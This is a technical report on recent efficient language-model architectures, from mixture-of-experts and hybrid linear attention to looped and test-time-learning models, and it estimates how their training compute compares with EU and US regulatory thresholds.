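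For DeepSeek-V3's proportions and training compute, the formula gives a gain of about 12, so an equally good dense model would have taken 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Meta's dense Llama 3.1 405B, which took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, provides a rough check. That is also about 12 times as much as DeepSeek-V3 took, and *How DeepSeek Did It* reports that DeepSeek-V3 performed better. The match is partly luck, since the two models also differed in data and training methods.

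The formula can't hold indefinitely. It was fitted to runs of at most 3 × 10^20 FLOP, about a ten-thousandth of DeepSeek-V3's compute. At 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, it predicts a gain above 18 for the same design, which would mean that the sparse model outperforms a dense one with the same total number of parameters. That is hardly plausible. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) describes conditions in which extra experts mainly change a scaling law's constants and not its exponents, so the gain would stop growing with compute. Good evidence supports a saving of several times, and for DeepSeek-V3 it could be 5× or 12×. The constant 2× that Gundlach and colleagues assumed, and that Forethought objected to, looks too low for current designs.

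### How far the design has spread

By November 2026, nearly all the largest open-weight models used a mixture of experts. Mixtral, an early example from the French company Mistral AI, used more than a quarter of its parameters for each token (*Assembly of Experts*, 2025). Recent models use between 3 and 6%. Mistral's flagship grew from 675 billion parameters (Mistral AI, *Introducing Mistral 3*, 2025) to 1.05 trillion (Mistral AI, *Mistral Large 4*, 2026), but it uses only 11 billion more for each token.

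*Kimi K2* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has about a trillion parameters. Its successor, *Kimi K3*, has 2.8 trillion, and its layers select 16 of 896 experts, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). DeepSeek kept its expert design almost unchanged in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), but it dropped the four-machine limit and now uses a fixed rule in the first few layers to assign experts based on the token itself.

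| Model | Year | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2023 | 46.7 billion | 13 billion | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 3.2% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 2025 | 675 billion | 41 billion | 6.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 284 billion | 13 billion | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
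| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 2026 | 1.05 trillion | 52 billion | 5.0% |

The design has also spread beyond these companies. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 688-billion-parameter model from South Korea's government-backed AI programme. The developer raised the number of selectable experts from 192 to 256 but kept the active parameters at 33 billion, so the model grew without increasing the computation per token, as calculated by the rule.

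Small models are more often dense than large ones, because a phone or a single chip runs out of memory before it runs out of computing power. *K2-Horizon* (2026) introduces a family of models. Those with 0.9 to 32 billion parameters are dense or nearly all dense, and the largest, with 375 billion, is a mixture of experts. Mistral's models with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters are also dense.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, which works out to 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold. This estimate leaves out post-training and part of the attention computation, so a full count could well put the model above the threshold. Training a dense network of the same total size on the same tokens would have taken 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above the EU, California and New York thresholds. Kimi K3 has more active parameters and would reach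 the EU's threshold after 16 trillion training tokens, about as many as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.

### New connections between layers

DeepSeek and Moonshot have also changed how layers pass on their results. In the standard transformer, each layer receives the token's initial vector plus the sum of all earlier layers' outputs. As the sum grows, each new output becomes a smaller part of it, and later layers can't easily recover what any one early layer contributed.

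Hyper-connections keep several versions of the vector, usually four, known as streams. Learned weights combine the streams into one input for the layer. Other weights add the layer's output back to each stream, and a small matrix mixes the streams with one another:

X_new = B X + C F(A X)

X holds the four streams, F is the layer, and A, B and C are the weights for reading, mixing and writing. The layer still runs only once, so the extra computation is small. But the mixing repeats in every layer, and if it enlarged the numbers by 10% each time, they would grow about 300-fold over 60 layers. Training with plain hyper-connections is often unstable for this reason. DeepSeek's version, mHC, requires the entries of B to be non-negative and each row and column to add up to one, so the mixing can only average the streams.

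In *mHC* (2025), DeepSeek trained 27-billion-parameter models with standard connections, plain hyper-connections and mHC. The final loss with mHC was 0.021 lower than with standard connections, and the average score on eight benchmarks rose from 53.1 to 57.6. Plain hyper-connections scored 56.7, so the constraint that mHC adds contributed more to stability than to ability.

In Moonshot's attention residuals, each layer takes a weighted sum of all earlier outputs and sets the weights itself, much as attention does with tokens. To save memory, the practical version first adds up the outputs within blocks of layers. *Attention Residuals* (Chen et al., 2026) reports that this version matches a standard model trained with 1.25 times the compute.

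*Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (Qin, Zhang et al., 2026) compared both methods with standard connections at four model sizes and found average gains of 1.30× for mHC and 1.35× for attention residuals. The paper's own method, which gives each layer several differently processed versions of the earlier outputs, reached 1.58× and added only 0.5% to training FLOP in the largest model. Others need to confirm that result, since researchers tend to tune their own design best. The paper also found that the gains from mHC and attention residuals overlap. In a model of 10 billion parameters, attention residuals lowered the loss from 1.898 to 1.867, and adding mHC lowered it only to 1.861.

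Other tests mostly gave similar results. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that attention residuals lowered the loss by about 0.017 in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters. *GHC* (2026) finds that a refined form of hyper-connections improves training efficiency by 35% over standard connections and by 10% over a simpler form. However, *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) found that attention residuals did worse than standard connections in an 8-billion-parameter model. That run lasted only 10,000 steps, or about 1.3 billion tokens, too short to outweigh the longer tests.

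DeepSeek-V4 uses mHC, *Motif 3* (2026) uses a modified form of it, and Kimi K3 uses attention residuals. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports Moonshot's statement that training Kimi K3 was about 2.5 times as efficient as training its predecessor, but that figure also includes the effects of new attention, sparser experts and better data. The measured gains from connections alone are much smaller than those from mixture of experts, but they are large enough to matter near a threshold. If the 1.30× gain from mHC holds at DeepSeek-V4-Pro's scale, an equally good model with standard connections would have needed about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold.

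## Designs that make long inputs and outputs cheaper

A mixture of experts reduces the computing resources needed for the feed-forward part of a layer, but not for attention. This hardly matters for a short question, but when a model reads a large body of code or works on one task for hours, attention can use more resources than any other part. Developers have therefore redesigned attention, and the new designs save far more resources in running models than in training them.

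### Why long texts are expensive

A layer runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel. Each head compares every token with itself and all earlier tokens. Doubling the length of a text therefore roughly quadruples the comparisons, from about 500,000 per head for 1,000 tokens to about 2 million for 2,000.

Memory grows with length too. To write a new token, the model needs the keys and values of all the earlier ones. Recalculating them every time would be wasteful, so the software stores them in a key-value cache. Take a network with 80 layers, each with 8 key-value heads of dimension 128, and two bytes per number. Each token adds one key and one value per head:

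2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes

That is about 0.33 MB a token, or 43 GB for a text of 131,072 tokens. A single conversation of a million tokens would take 328 GB, more than four H100 chips can hold. The chips must also read the whole cache to generate each new token, so generation slows down as the text grows.

This example already includes one memory-saving method. In the original transformer, every head had its own keys and values, but many newer models let several query heads share a set. This makes the cache smaller, though it still grows with every token. Merrill, Li and colleagues, in *Olmo Hybrid*, a study from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), calculate that going from 32 key-value heads to 8 reduces one layer's cache for 32,768 tokens from 537 MB to 134 MB.

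### Compressing the keys and values

Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek uses in V3, stores one fairly short vector c per token in each layer. A matrix W can rebuild a head's key from it, and another matrix can rebuild the value. The software doesn't have to carry out the rebuilding for each stored token, because it can apply the matrix to the query instead:

q · (W c) = (Wᵀ q) · c

All the heads can then work from the same stored vector. It has 512 numbers, plus 64 that record word order, according to *Hardware-Efficient Attention for Fast Decoding* (2025). Over 61 layers, that comes to 70,272 bytes per token, the figure *NVFP4-MLA* (2026) gives for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on V3. A text of 131,072 tokens takes 9.2 GB, about a fifth as much as in the earlier example. Storing the vectors in a 4-bit format shrinks the cache by another factor of 3.2, though this does not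 change the architecture.

Latent attention doesn't reduce the number of comparisons, and each one takes more computation because the stored vector is longer than an ordinary key. The cache is also harder to divide between chips. Eight chips can split an ordinary eight-head cache so that each holds one head's share, which is 41 KB a token in the example. A latent attention cache can't be split by head, so each chip needs a full copy, at 70 KB a token. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026), an account by engineers who write software for running models, describes a method in which each chip stores every eighth token and the chips exchange partial results once per layer. Eight chips can then hold about 7.9 times as much text.

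### Attending to selected tokens

Most earlier tokens contribute very little to any given new one, so a model could save computation by skipping them. It first needs a cheap way to find the ones that matter. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) introduced DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which does this with a small component called the indexer. For each new token t, the indexer scores every earlier token s:

I(t, s) = Σⱼ wⱼ × ReLU(qⱼ · kₛ)

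The short query vectors qⱼ and the weights wⱼ are made from token t, and the short key kₛ is made from token s. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The software picks the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores, and the layer runs full attention only on those. At position 131,072, this cuts the number of tokens that full attention covers by a factor of 64.

DeepSeek added the mechanism to an existing model, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus. It first trained only the indexer, on 2.1 billion tokens, to imitate the weights that full attention gave to each token. It then switched on the selection and trained the whole network on another 944 billion tokens. This second stage took an estimated 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP, based on the 6 × N × D rule and V3's 37 billion active parameters. That is about 6% of the computation used to pre-train V3. A developer can thus give a large model a new attention mechanism with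 a small fraction of the computation used to train it originally.

After the selection, full attention takes the same amount of computation for every token, so its total computation grows in proportion to the length of the text. The indexer's total computation still grows with the square of the length, because it scores every earlier token for each new one. Each score takes little computation only because the indexer's vectors are short and it can run in 8-bit numbers. If scoring a token took 1% as much computation as attending to it, the indexer would need as much computation as full attention to the selected tokens at a length of about 205,000 tokens, and five times as much at a million.

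DeepSeek measured the cost of its deployed service on H800 chips and reports a significant speed-up on long texts. V3.2-Exp, an experimental release with the same architecture, performed about as well as its predecessor on DeepSeek's benchmarks. Users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous answers, rated the two models nearly equal, and V3.2-Exp scored four points higher in an outside test of reasoning over long documents. The comparison somewhat favours the new design because V3.2-Exp was trained on nearly a trillion more tokens, all in long sequences.

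Sparse attention has two drawbacks. If the indexer gives a relevant token too low a score, the layer can't use it. Selection also saves no memory, because the cache has to keep every earlier token in case the indexer selects it later.

*DeepSeek-V4* combines selection with compression along the text. Some layers merge the keys and values of several neighbouring tokens into one entry and then select among the entries. Other layers merge many more tokens into each entry and attend to all the entries. Both kinds keep the most recent tokens uncompressed, because merging loses detail and a model is most likely to need detail from nearby text. DeepSeek estimates that, at a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of V3.2's computation per token and 10% of its cache, although it has more active parameters. The cache is about 2% as large as an ordinary one with eight heads of dimension 128, which would reduce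 the 328 GB in the earlier example to about 7 GB. The computation estimate converts operations to their 8-bit equivalents, so part of that saving may come from number formats, and the Commission's method of counting would ignore that part.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes another redesign, which reduces the indexer's computation. Layers reuse one another's selections, and some indexers search only candidates that an earlier indexer has chosen. The model also skips the full computation in the second half of the network for most of the prompt, so it uses 8 billion parameters for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes.

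### Replacing the cache with a fixed-size state

Linear attention removes the softmax from the attention formula. The output for token t is then a plain sum over earlier tokens, which can be regrouped:

Σ vₛ (kₛ · qₜ) = (Σ vₛ kₛᵀ) qₜ = S qₜ

The matrix S is called the state. Each new token adds its own v kᵀ to S, and the model no longer needs the earlier keys and values, so memory and computation per token stay constant. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) shows that a linear-attention head is equivalent to a recurrent network with a state of d² + d numbers. For a dimension of 128, that is 16,512 numbers, about as many as an ordinary head stores for 65 tokens. The LSTM also had a fixed-size state, but it had to process its training text one token at a time, whereas linear attention can process many tokens in parallel. State-space models such as Mamba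 also update a fixed-size state at each token, and they control how quickly old information fades from it.

The drawback is weak recall. Reading the state with a key returns exactly the value stored with it only if the other keys are perpendicular to that key. In 128 dimensions, at most 128 vectors can be perpendicular to one another, so with more keys than that, the stored values start to mix. A model asked for a phone number from page 3 of a long document may return a blend of several numbers. Ai2 gives the same explanation for why these models can struggle with precise recall.

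Newer designs make better use of the fixed-size state. In Moonshot's Kimi Delta Attention, the model looks up what the state already holds under each token's key, then writes only the difference between that and the new value. This corrects the old entry, whereas plain linear attention would add the new value to it. Each row of the state also fades at its own rate, whereas the similar Gated DeltaNet has one rate per head. In tests on models of 5 to 15 billion parameters, *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* found that replacing Gated DeltaNet with Kimi Delta Attention lowered the loss by about 0.02 and raised mathematics scores by 2 to 6 percentage points. Both designs are still limited by how much a fixed-size state can hold.

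### Hybrids

Hybrids use a fixed-size state in most layers and keep full attention in a minority for recall. *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) sets the number of layers that keep full attention and makes the rest linear. A common ratio is three linear layers to one full layer. Some developers replace full attention with sliding-window attention, which covers only the last few thousand tokens. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) notes that this keeps memory constant at any length, but no layer can then look up a distant token directly.

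Hybrids are already in wide use. Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* says that Qwen and Kimi use the Gated DeltaNet approach, while IBM's Granite and Nvidia's Nemotron use Mamba layers. The largest open-weight example is Kimi K3, with 69 linear layers and 24 layers of latent attention. SGLang's developers calculate that K3's cache takes 27 KB per token, compared with 105 KB if all 93 layers used latent attention. The linear layers add a fixed 54 MB per chip when the model runs across eight chips, so the hybrid uses less memory than the all-attention version for any text longer than about 700 tokens.

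Moonshot had tested the design on a smaller model. In *Kimi Linear*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a hybrid with 48 billion total and 3 billion active parameters, and compared it with a full-attention model that used latent attention throughout and had the same training recipe. The hybrid did better on all the tasks they tested, including short ones. A Chinese translation of the report, *Kimi Linear* (2026), shows that after 1.4 trillion training tokens the hybrid scored 51.0 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and the full-attention model scored 47.2. On RULER, which tests retrieval from long texts, they scored 84.3 and 81.3 at 128,000 tokens. *Exact Linear Attention* (2026) reports that at a million tokens the hybrid took 1.84 milliseconds to write a token and the full-attention model took 11.48. The hybrid's cache was only about four times smaller, so the rest of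 the roughly sixfold speed-up probably comes from handling more requests at once in the freed memory.

Merrill and colleagues provide evidence from a group that wasn't selling the design. They trained a 7-billion-parameter hybrid on up to 6 trillion tokens and kept the recipe close to that of their earlier transformer, Olmo 3. The hybrid reached the same loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens and the same score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, with 49% fewer. Because the two models are nearly the same size, this amounts to a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.5 on loss and 1.9 on MMLU. The results were less uniform on tests that the team had not used while developing Olmo 3: the final hybrid did better on two and slightly worse on two. Their RULER scores show where the hybrid helps:

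| Model | 4k tokens | 8k | 16k | 32k | 64k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 95.8 | 89.3 | 83.2 | 78.9 | 70.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid, same method of extending length | 92.8 | 91.3 | 90.0 | 84.7 | 76.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid, position encoding removed | 92.2 | 89.8 | 88.4 | 86.2 | 85.0 |

The headline gain of 14 points at 64,000 tokens comes from comparing the top and bottom rows. When both models use the same method of extending length, the gain is 6 points, and at 4,000 tokens the hybrid does 3 points worse. Olmo 3 is a fairly weak baseline for long inputs, because three quarters of its layers already used sliding windows and the hybrid replaced only those layers.

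To see whether the advantage would last at larger scale, Merrill and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models of up to a billion parameters. They used a form with separate terms for parameters N and training tokens D:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

With both exponents set to 0.22 for every design, B was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer. If the other terms are equal, the transformer needs (94.9 / 83.7)^(1/0.22), or about 1.8, times as many tokens to reach the same loss. The paper's own projections of this ratio rise from 1.3 at a billion parameters to 1.9 at 70 billion. But when the exponents could vary, the differences between designs were too small to distinguish from noise, so the evidence that the gain grows with scale is weak. At 10^22 FLOP, the predicted difference in loss is 0.042, with a 95% interval that runs from a clear advantage for the hybrid to a small advantage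 for the transformer.

The hybrid may learn faster because recurrent layers can do things that attention can't. Merrill and colleagues prove that their version of Gated DeltaNet can track a changing state through a long sequence, such as the value of a variable as a program runs, which a transformer can't do reliably. They also prove that a hybrid can represent some problems related to running code that neither recurrent layers nor attention can represent alone. These results are a plausible explanation for the hybrid's better scaling, but applying them to ordinary text relies on a simplified model of learning.

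Recall in a hybrid model depends heavily on its few attention layers. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) cites earlier work in which a small share of such layers largely closed the gap with transformers. It also finds that the linear layers build the query that the attention layers search with, so damage to either kind can break retrieval. *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* (2026) describes such a failure, in which further training on step-by-step reasoning harmed long-range recall. A developer who tests a hybrid's recall before post-training should therefore test it again afterwards. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) points out that Moonshot's evidence for Kimi K3's million-token limit consists of benchmark scores and doesn't include measurements of how the model's attention behaves at that length.

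Hybrids also make it harder to reuse earlier computation. With ordinary attention, two conversations that begin with the same document can share its cache, because stored keys and values never change. A linear layer overwrites its state at every token and can't recover earlier states. According to LMSYS, the software therefore has to save copies of the state at intervals and recalculate from the nearest copy. The full-attention layers also still compare every pair of tokens, so a hybrid in which a quarter of the layers use full attention still does a quarter of the quadratic computation of a full-attention model.

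### Writing many tokens at once

All the designs described so far write one token per pass through the network, so the time to write an answer grows at least in proportion to its length. *Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (Kim, Hooper and colleagues, 2025) points out that this uses chips poorly, because each pass does little calculation for the amount of data it reads from memory. Diffusion language models produce several tokens per pass. The network is usually still a transformer, but each token can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones.

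*Why Diffusion Language Models Struggle with Truly Parallel (Non-Autoregressive) Decoding?* (2026) describes the most common version, masked diffusion. During training, the software hides a random share of the tokens, anywhere from none to all, and the network learns to predict the hidden ones. To write, the model starts with a row of blanks and fills in some of them on each pass. If it fills eight at a time, an 800-token answer takes 100 passes. But the model chooses the tokens within a pass independently, so they may not fit together. If "New York" and "Los Angeles" both fit two blanks, the model may write "New Angeles". Filling fewer blanks per pass reduces such errors but slows the model down.

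These models have also needed much more compute to train. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) lists earlier studies in which different kinds of diffusion model needed 16, 20 and 23 times the compute of an ordinary model to predict equally well. The paper claims to reduce the 16-fold gap substantially. Diffusion also has an advantage when text is scarce, because diffusion models eventually overtake ordinary ones if both train on the same text many times. With a 16-fold gap, a diffusion model as good as DeepSeek-V3 would take about 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, well above the EU's threshold, even if it were cheaper to run.

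Developers can avoid most of that penalty by converting a finished model. *SDAR* (2025) trains an ordinary model to write in blocks, filling in each block in parallel and using a normal cache for the blocks before it. *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion* (2026) presents a model that can write either one token at a time or several in parallel. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) reports that diffusion models went from small prototypes to commercial products in two years and can write several times as fast as ordinary models. It leaves open whether they can also become more capable.

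### Why training compute misses most of the saving

Developers do most pre-training on fairly short sequences. By the T / 8d ratio from *How To Scale Your Model*, a network with a width of 8,192 and training sequences of 8,192 tokens spends an eighth as much computation on comparisons as on everything else. A design that eliminated the computation for comparisons would therefore reduce training compute by only 11%. The 6 × N × D rule would show no reduction, because it leaves the comparisons out. Training would not become much faster either, since *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* cites earlier findings that linear attention becomes faster than standard attention only from about 8,000 tokens. The gain that Merrill and colleagues measured does reduce training compute, but it comes from learning more per token, not from reducing the computation spent on comparisons.

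At 131,072 tokens, the same network uses twice as much compute on comparisons as on everything else, and at a million tokens about 15 times as much. Agents, models that carry out a task through a long series of actions, often work with texts of this length. If a coding agent takes 100 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens to the record, the model needs the whole record at every step. That adds up to about 10 million tokens of input, although only 200,000 of them are new. Moonshot AI charges $3.00 per million input tokens for Kimi K3, or $0.30 if the tokens are still in the cache. Without a cache, the input would cost about $30. Moonshot says its cache covers more than 90% of the input in coding, and at 90% the input would cost less than $6. A provider can keep more conversations in memory between steps if each one's cache is smaller.

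Cache size also limits how many answers a group of chips can generate at once. Eight H100s have 640 GB of memory, and a network with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 GB of it. The remaining 500 GB has room for 11 texts of 131,072 tokens with the ordinary cache from the first example, or 46 with a hybrid design that cuts the cache to a quarter of that size.

More efficient attention matters for reinforcement learning, in which a model may write many long answers before each update. DeepSeek reports that post-training V3.2 cost more than 10% as much as pre-training, and says the inefficiency of standard attention on long sequences is one obstacle to doing more post-training. Generating those answers is part of the training run, so more efficient attention will have a larger effect on training FLOP as reinforcement learning takes up more of the total and the answers get longer.

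## Designs that reason in hidden states or learn after training

A transformer passes every token through the same number of layers, however hard the question is. Reasoning models get around this limit by writing out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, and reading them back in. Some newer designs do more of the reasoning in internal vectors before they write anything, which is called latent reasoning. Others let part of the network keep learning while people use the model. Developers pursue these designs more for new abilities than for efficiency, and both kinds make a model harder to check from outside.

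*Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) distinguishes two ways to reason without readable text. A model can produce extra tokens that aren't words. Coconut, for example, feeds the network's final vector back in where the next word would go. Or a model can repeat some of its layers without lengthening the text. Most of the recent work and public argument concerns repeated layers.

### How a looped model works

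A looped model, also called a recurrent-depth model, runs the same block of layers several times before it predicts a token. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, describe a well-documented example. The first layers turn the text into vectors e. The looped block R then starts from random numbers s₀ and refines them over r passes:

sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁)

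The block receives e again on every pass, so the result depends on the text rather than the random starting point. The last layers then turn the final result into probabilities for the next token.

The model has 3.5 billion parameters and only eight layers, four of them in the loop. With 32 passes through the loop, each token goes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. During training, the number of passes varied randomly, averaging 32, so the model learned to work at different depths, and whoever runs it can choose how many passes to use.

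Looping saves parameters, but each pass takes as many operations as a new set of layers would. If each parameter counts once, the 6 × N × D rule gives 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP for the 800 billion training tokens. Geiping and colleagues estimate that training took nearly as much computation as a transformer with 32 billion parameters would need. That would be 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, nine times the first figure. An estimate based on a looped model's published size can therefore be far too low, unless it counts each looped parameter once per pass.

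### What the extra passes achieve

Extra passes help most with problems that take several steps. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model solved none with one pass and up to 42% with 32. On SciQ, which mostly tests recall of scientific facts, it scored 91.5% with 8 passes and 93.5% with 32.

Geiping and colleagues also trained an otherwise identical model that ran the block only once. After training on 180 billion tokens, the looped model solved 10% of the GSM8K problems and the single-pass model solved 2%. But the single-pass model had used only a fraction of the computation, so this comparison can't show whether looping is a good use of computation.

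Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, ran a fairer test. In all 116 of their training runs, each token passed through 20 layers, but the models with more loops had fewer distinct layers. Computation per token was then about the same for models of the same width. They fitted a scaling law in which the usual parameter count becomes:

N_eff = N_once + r^φ × N_rec

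N_once is the number of parameters that run once, and N_rec is the number in the loop. If φ were 1, repeating a layer would be as good as adding a new one, and if φ were 0, repeating it would add nothing. The fitted value was 0.46. At that value, a block looped four times performs like an unlooped block with about 1.9 (4^0.46) times as many parameters, but it takes four times the computation of a single pass.

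In their example, a looped model with 410 million parameters performs as well as an ordinary model with 580 million but takes as much compute to train as one with a billion. On the same number of tokens, that is a compute-equivalent gain of about 0.58, and any value below 1 is a loss. The researchers checked this with a pair of models trained at 4 × 10^20 FLOP, about 20 times the compute of their largest other runs, and the looped model was behind by a similar margin.

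Kahn (2026) writes in a news article, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, that looped transformers have matched standard ones with 50 to 90% less computing power. That is hard to reconcile with the design, in which each pass through the looped layers takes as much computation as new layers would. The figure looks more like a saving in parameters, since Schwethelm and colleagues' looped models had 39 to 69% fewer parameters than ordinary models of the same width.

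However, average loss may understate how much loops help with reasoning. Schwethelm and colleagues cite earlier work in which looped models had a higher loss and knew fewer facts at equal compute, but matched or beat ordinary models on reasoning tests. The Decoder's *Math needs thinking time, everyday knowledge needs memory* describes a German study with the same pattern. A 12-layer model that could repeat each layer up to three times did 6.4% better on mathematics than a 36-layer model with the same computation, while loops barely helped with everyday knowledge. This makes sense because a new layer can store more knowledge, while a repeated layer can only apply the same knowledge again. But the looped model had only about 200 million parameters, so the size of the effect in a frontier model is unknown.

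Looped models are also hard to train. Geiping and colleagues' first two attempts failed, and in one the model learned to ignore the results of earlier passes. *Parcae* (Prairie, Novack and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the instability to a matrix that multiplies the vectors on every pass and can make them grow out of control, as the mixing in plain hyper-connections can. The Parcae design restricts the matrix so that it can only shrink the vectors. With up to 1.3 billion parameters, Parcae models reached as much as 87.5% of the quality of a transformer twice their size.

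The benefit of extra passes soon levels off. In a 140-million-parameter version of Parcae, going from one pass to four lowered the loss from 3.28 to 2.97, but eight passes lowered it only to 2.95. Each pass also delays the answer and, with a standard key-value cache, adds its own entries to memory. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out that many passes can therefore take up too much memory for small devices. Geiping and colleagues avoided much of this memory use by letting passes overwrite one another's entries, which didn't lower the model's performance on a conversation test.

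Developers can add loops to a finished model. According to Inc. Russia, the Chinese company Z.ai made GLM-5.4 by running 28 layers of its GLM-5 model twice and training it further. Z.ai reports the clearest gains in mathematics, science and long texts, and on some benchmarks the model wrote 10 to 14% fewer reasoning tokens. The shorter reasoning probably doesn't save computation overall. If GLM-5 has about 100 similar layers, the second pass adds 28% to the computation per token, so those answers would still take 10 to 15% more computation.

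The further training seems necessary. In October 2026, the Lithuanian company Digisensus repeated middle layers in two finished Qwen3.8 models without retraining them. *Looping transformers on the most popular open-source models* reports that none of the dozens of settings tested improved accuracy beyond noise. An earlier study found a gain of 2.6 percentage points for a 4-billion-parameter model and at most 1.1 for a 30-billion-parameter one. So someone who downloads an ordinary open-weight model can't make it much more capable just by looping it.

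### Tiny models that solve puzzles

Two very small looped models attracted attention in 2025 for their scores on ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests. Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model has 27 million parameters in two looped networks, one fast and one slow. The fast network updates its state several times, the slow network then updates once using the result, and the cycle repeats. An outer loop feeds the model's state back in for further refinement. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), who built the model at the company Sapient Intelligence, reported a score of 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, measured 32% on unpublished ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

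ARC Prize then changed parts of the system to find out what produced the score, and published the results in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025). Replacing the two networks with an ordinary transformer of similar size gave a result within about five points of the original score. The outer loop mattered much more, since a single round of refinement added 13 points. Most of the score also came from training on the example pairs of the test puzzles. Trained on those pairs alone, the model still scored 31%, compared with 41% for the full training set. It needs a learned label for each puzzle, so it can't attempt a puzzle whose examples weren't in its training data.

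The Tiny Recursive Model supports ARC Prize's finding that the hierarchy contributed little. In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), a researcher at Samsung, removed the hierarchy and kept one two-layer network with 7 million parameters. The network holds a draft answer and a working state. It updates the state several times, uses it to revise the answer, and repeats the process. The paper reports about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, and ARC Prize measured 40% and 6%.

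These scores are now far below those of the best models. Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* describes BDH-CQ, a 2026 model with 150 million parameters that also reasons in hidden loops. It scored almost 30% on ARC-AGI-1, but the article notes that many other models do much better. The best general models solve nearly all the puzzles in that version. Raschka's *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which uses interactive games. That run used software features designed by OpenAI, and Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software. The tiny models score remarkably well for their size, but they have been trained for particular puzzles and can't do the general work of a language model.

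### Memory that changes during use

In Titans, a design that Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni of Google proposed in *Titans* (2024), one component keeps changing as the model reads. This component is a small network M that serves as memory. For each token, the model produces a key k and a value v, looks up k in the memory and measures how far the result is from v:

loss = ‖M(k) − v‖²

It then adjusts M's parameters by a small step that reduces this loss, as in training, and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. Suppose the memory is a single number, 0.2, and for a key of 1 it should return 1. The error is 0.8, and with a step size of 0.25 the memory moves to 0.6. If the same token comes again, the error is 0.4 and the memory moves to 0.8. Surprising information therefore changes the memory more than familiar information does. Titans also carries part of each change over to the next tokens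 and lets old content fade.

The fixed-size states in hybrid models are a simpler form of the same idea. Each correction Kimi Delta Attention makes to its state amounts to one such step on a single matrix. Titans replaces the matrix with a network that can have several layers, which lets it store more complicated relationships.

Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni tested models with up to 760 million parameters. They report that Titans outperformed transformers and recurrent models of similar size at language modelling, handled inputs of more than 2 million tokens, and beat GPT-4 on BABILong, a test of combining facts scattered through a long text. *Titans Revisited* (2025), an independent reimplementation, found that Titans did not always beat established designs, although adding the memory improved on attention alone.

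*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to models whose parts update at different speeds. One feed-forward network might update after every few hundred tokens and another after many thousands, so that the slower one keeps information longer. The test model, Hope, had up to 1.3 billion parameters and did somewhat better than Titans and transformers of the same size on language and common-sense tests. Atlas, another successor to Titans from the same group, updates its memory using a window of recent tokens rather than only the latest one.

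All these tests used small models, and most of the evidence comes from the group that invented the designs. The tests measured language skills and recall within long texts. They don't show whether a large model could learn from months of use without losing earlier abilities, which is a much harder question.

### Which of these designs are in use

Z.ai has said that GLM-5.4 is looped, and it plans a successor with more parameters and more depth. Hybrid models, which are also in use, have a simpler form of memory that changes within a conversation. In Qwen3.8-27B, 48 of the 64 layers keep such a memory, according to Digisensus. The parameters of these hybrids don't change, and a new conversation can start with an empty memory.

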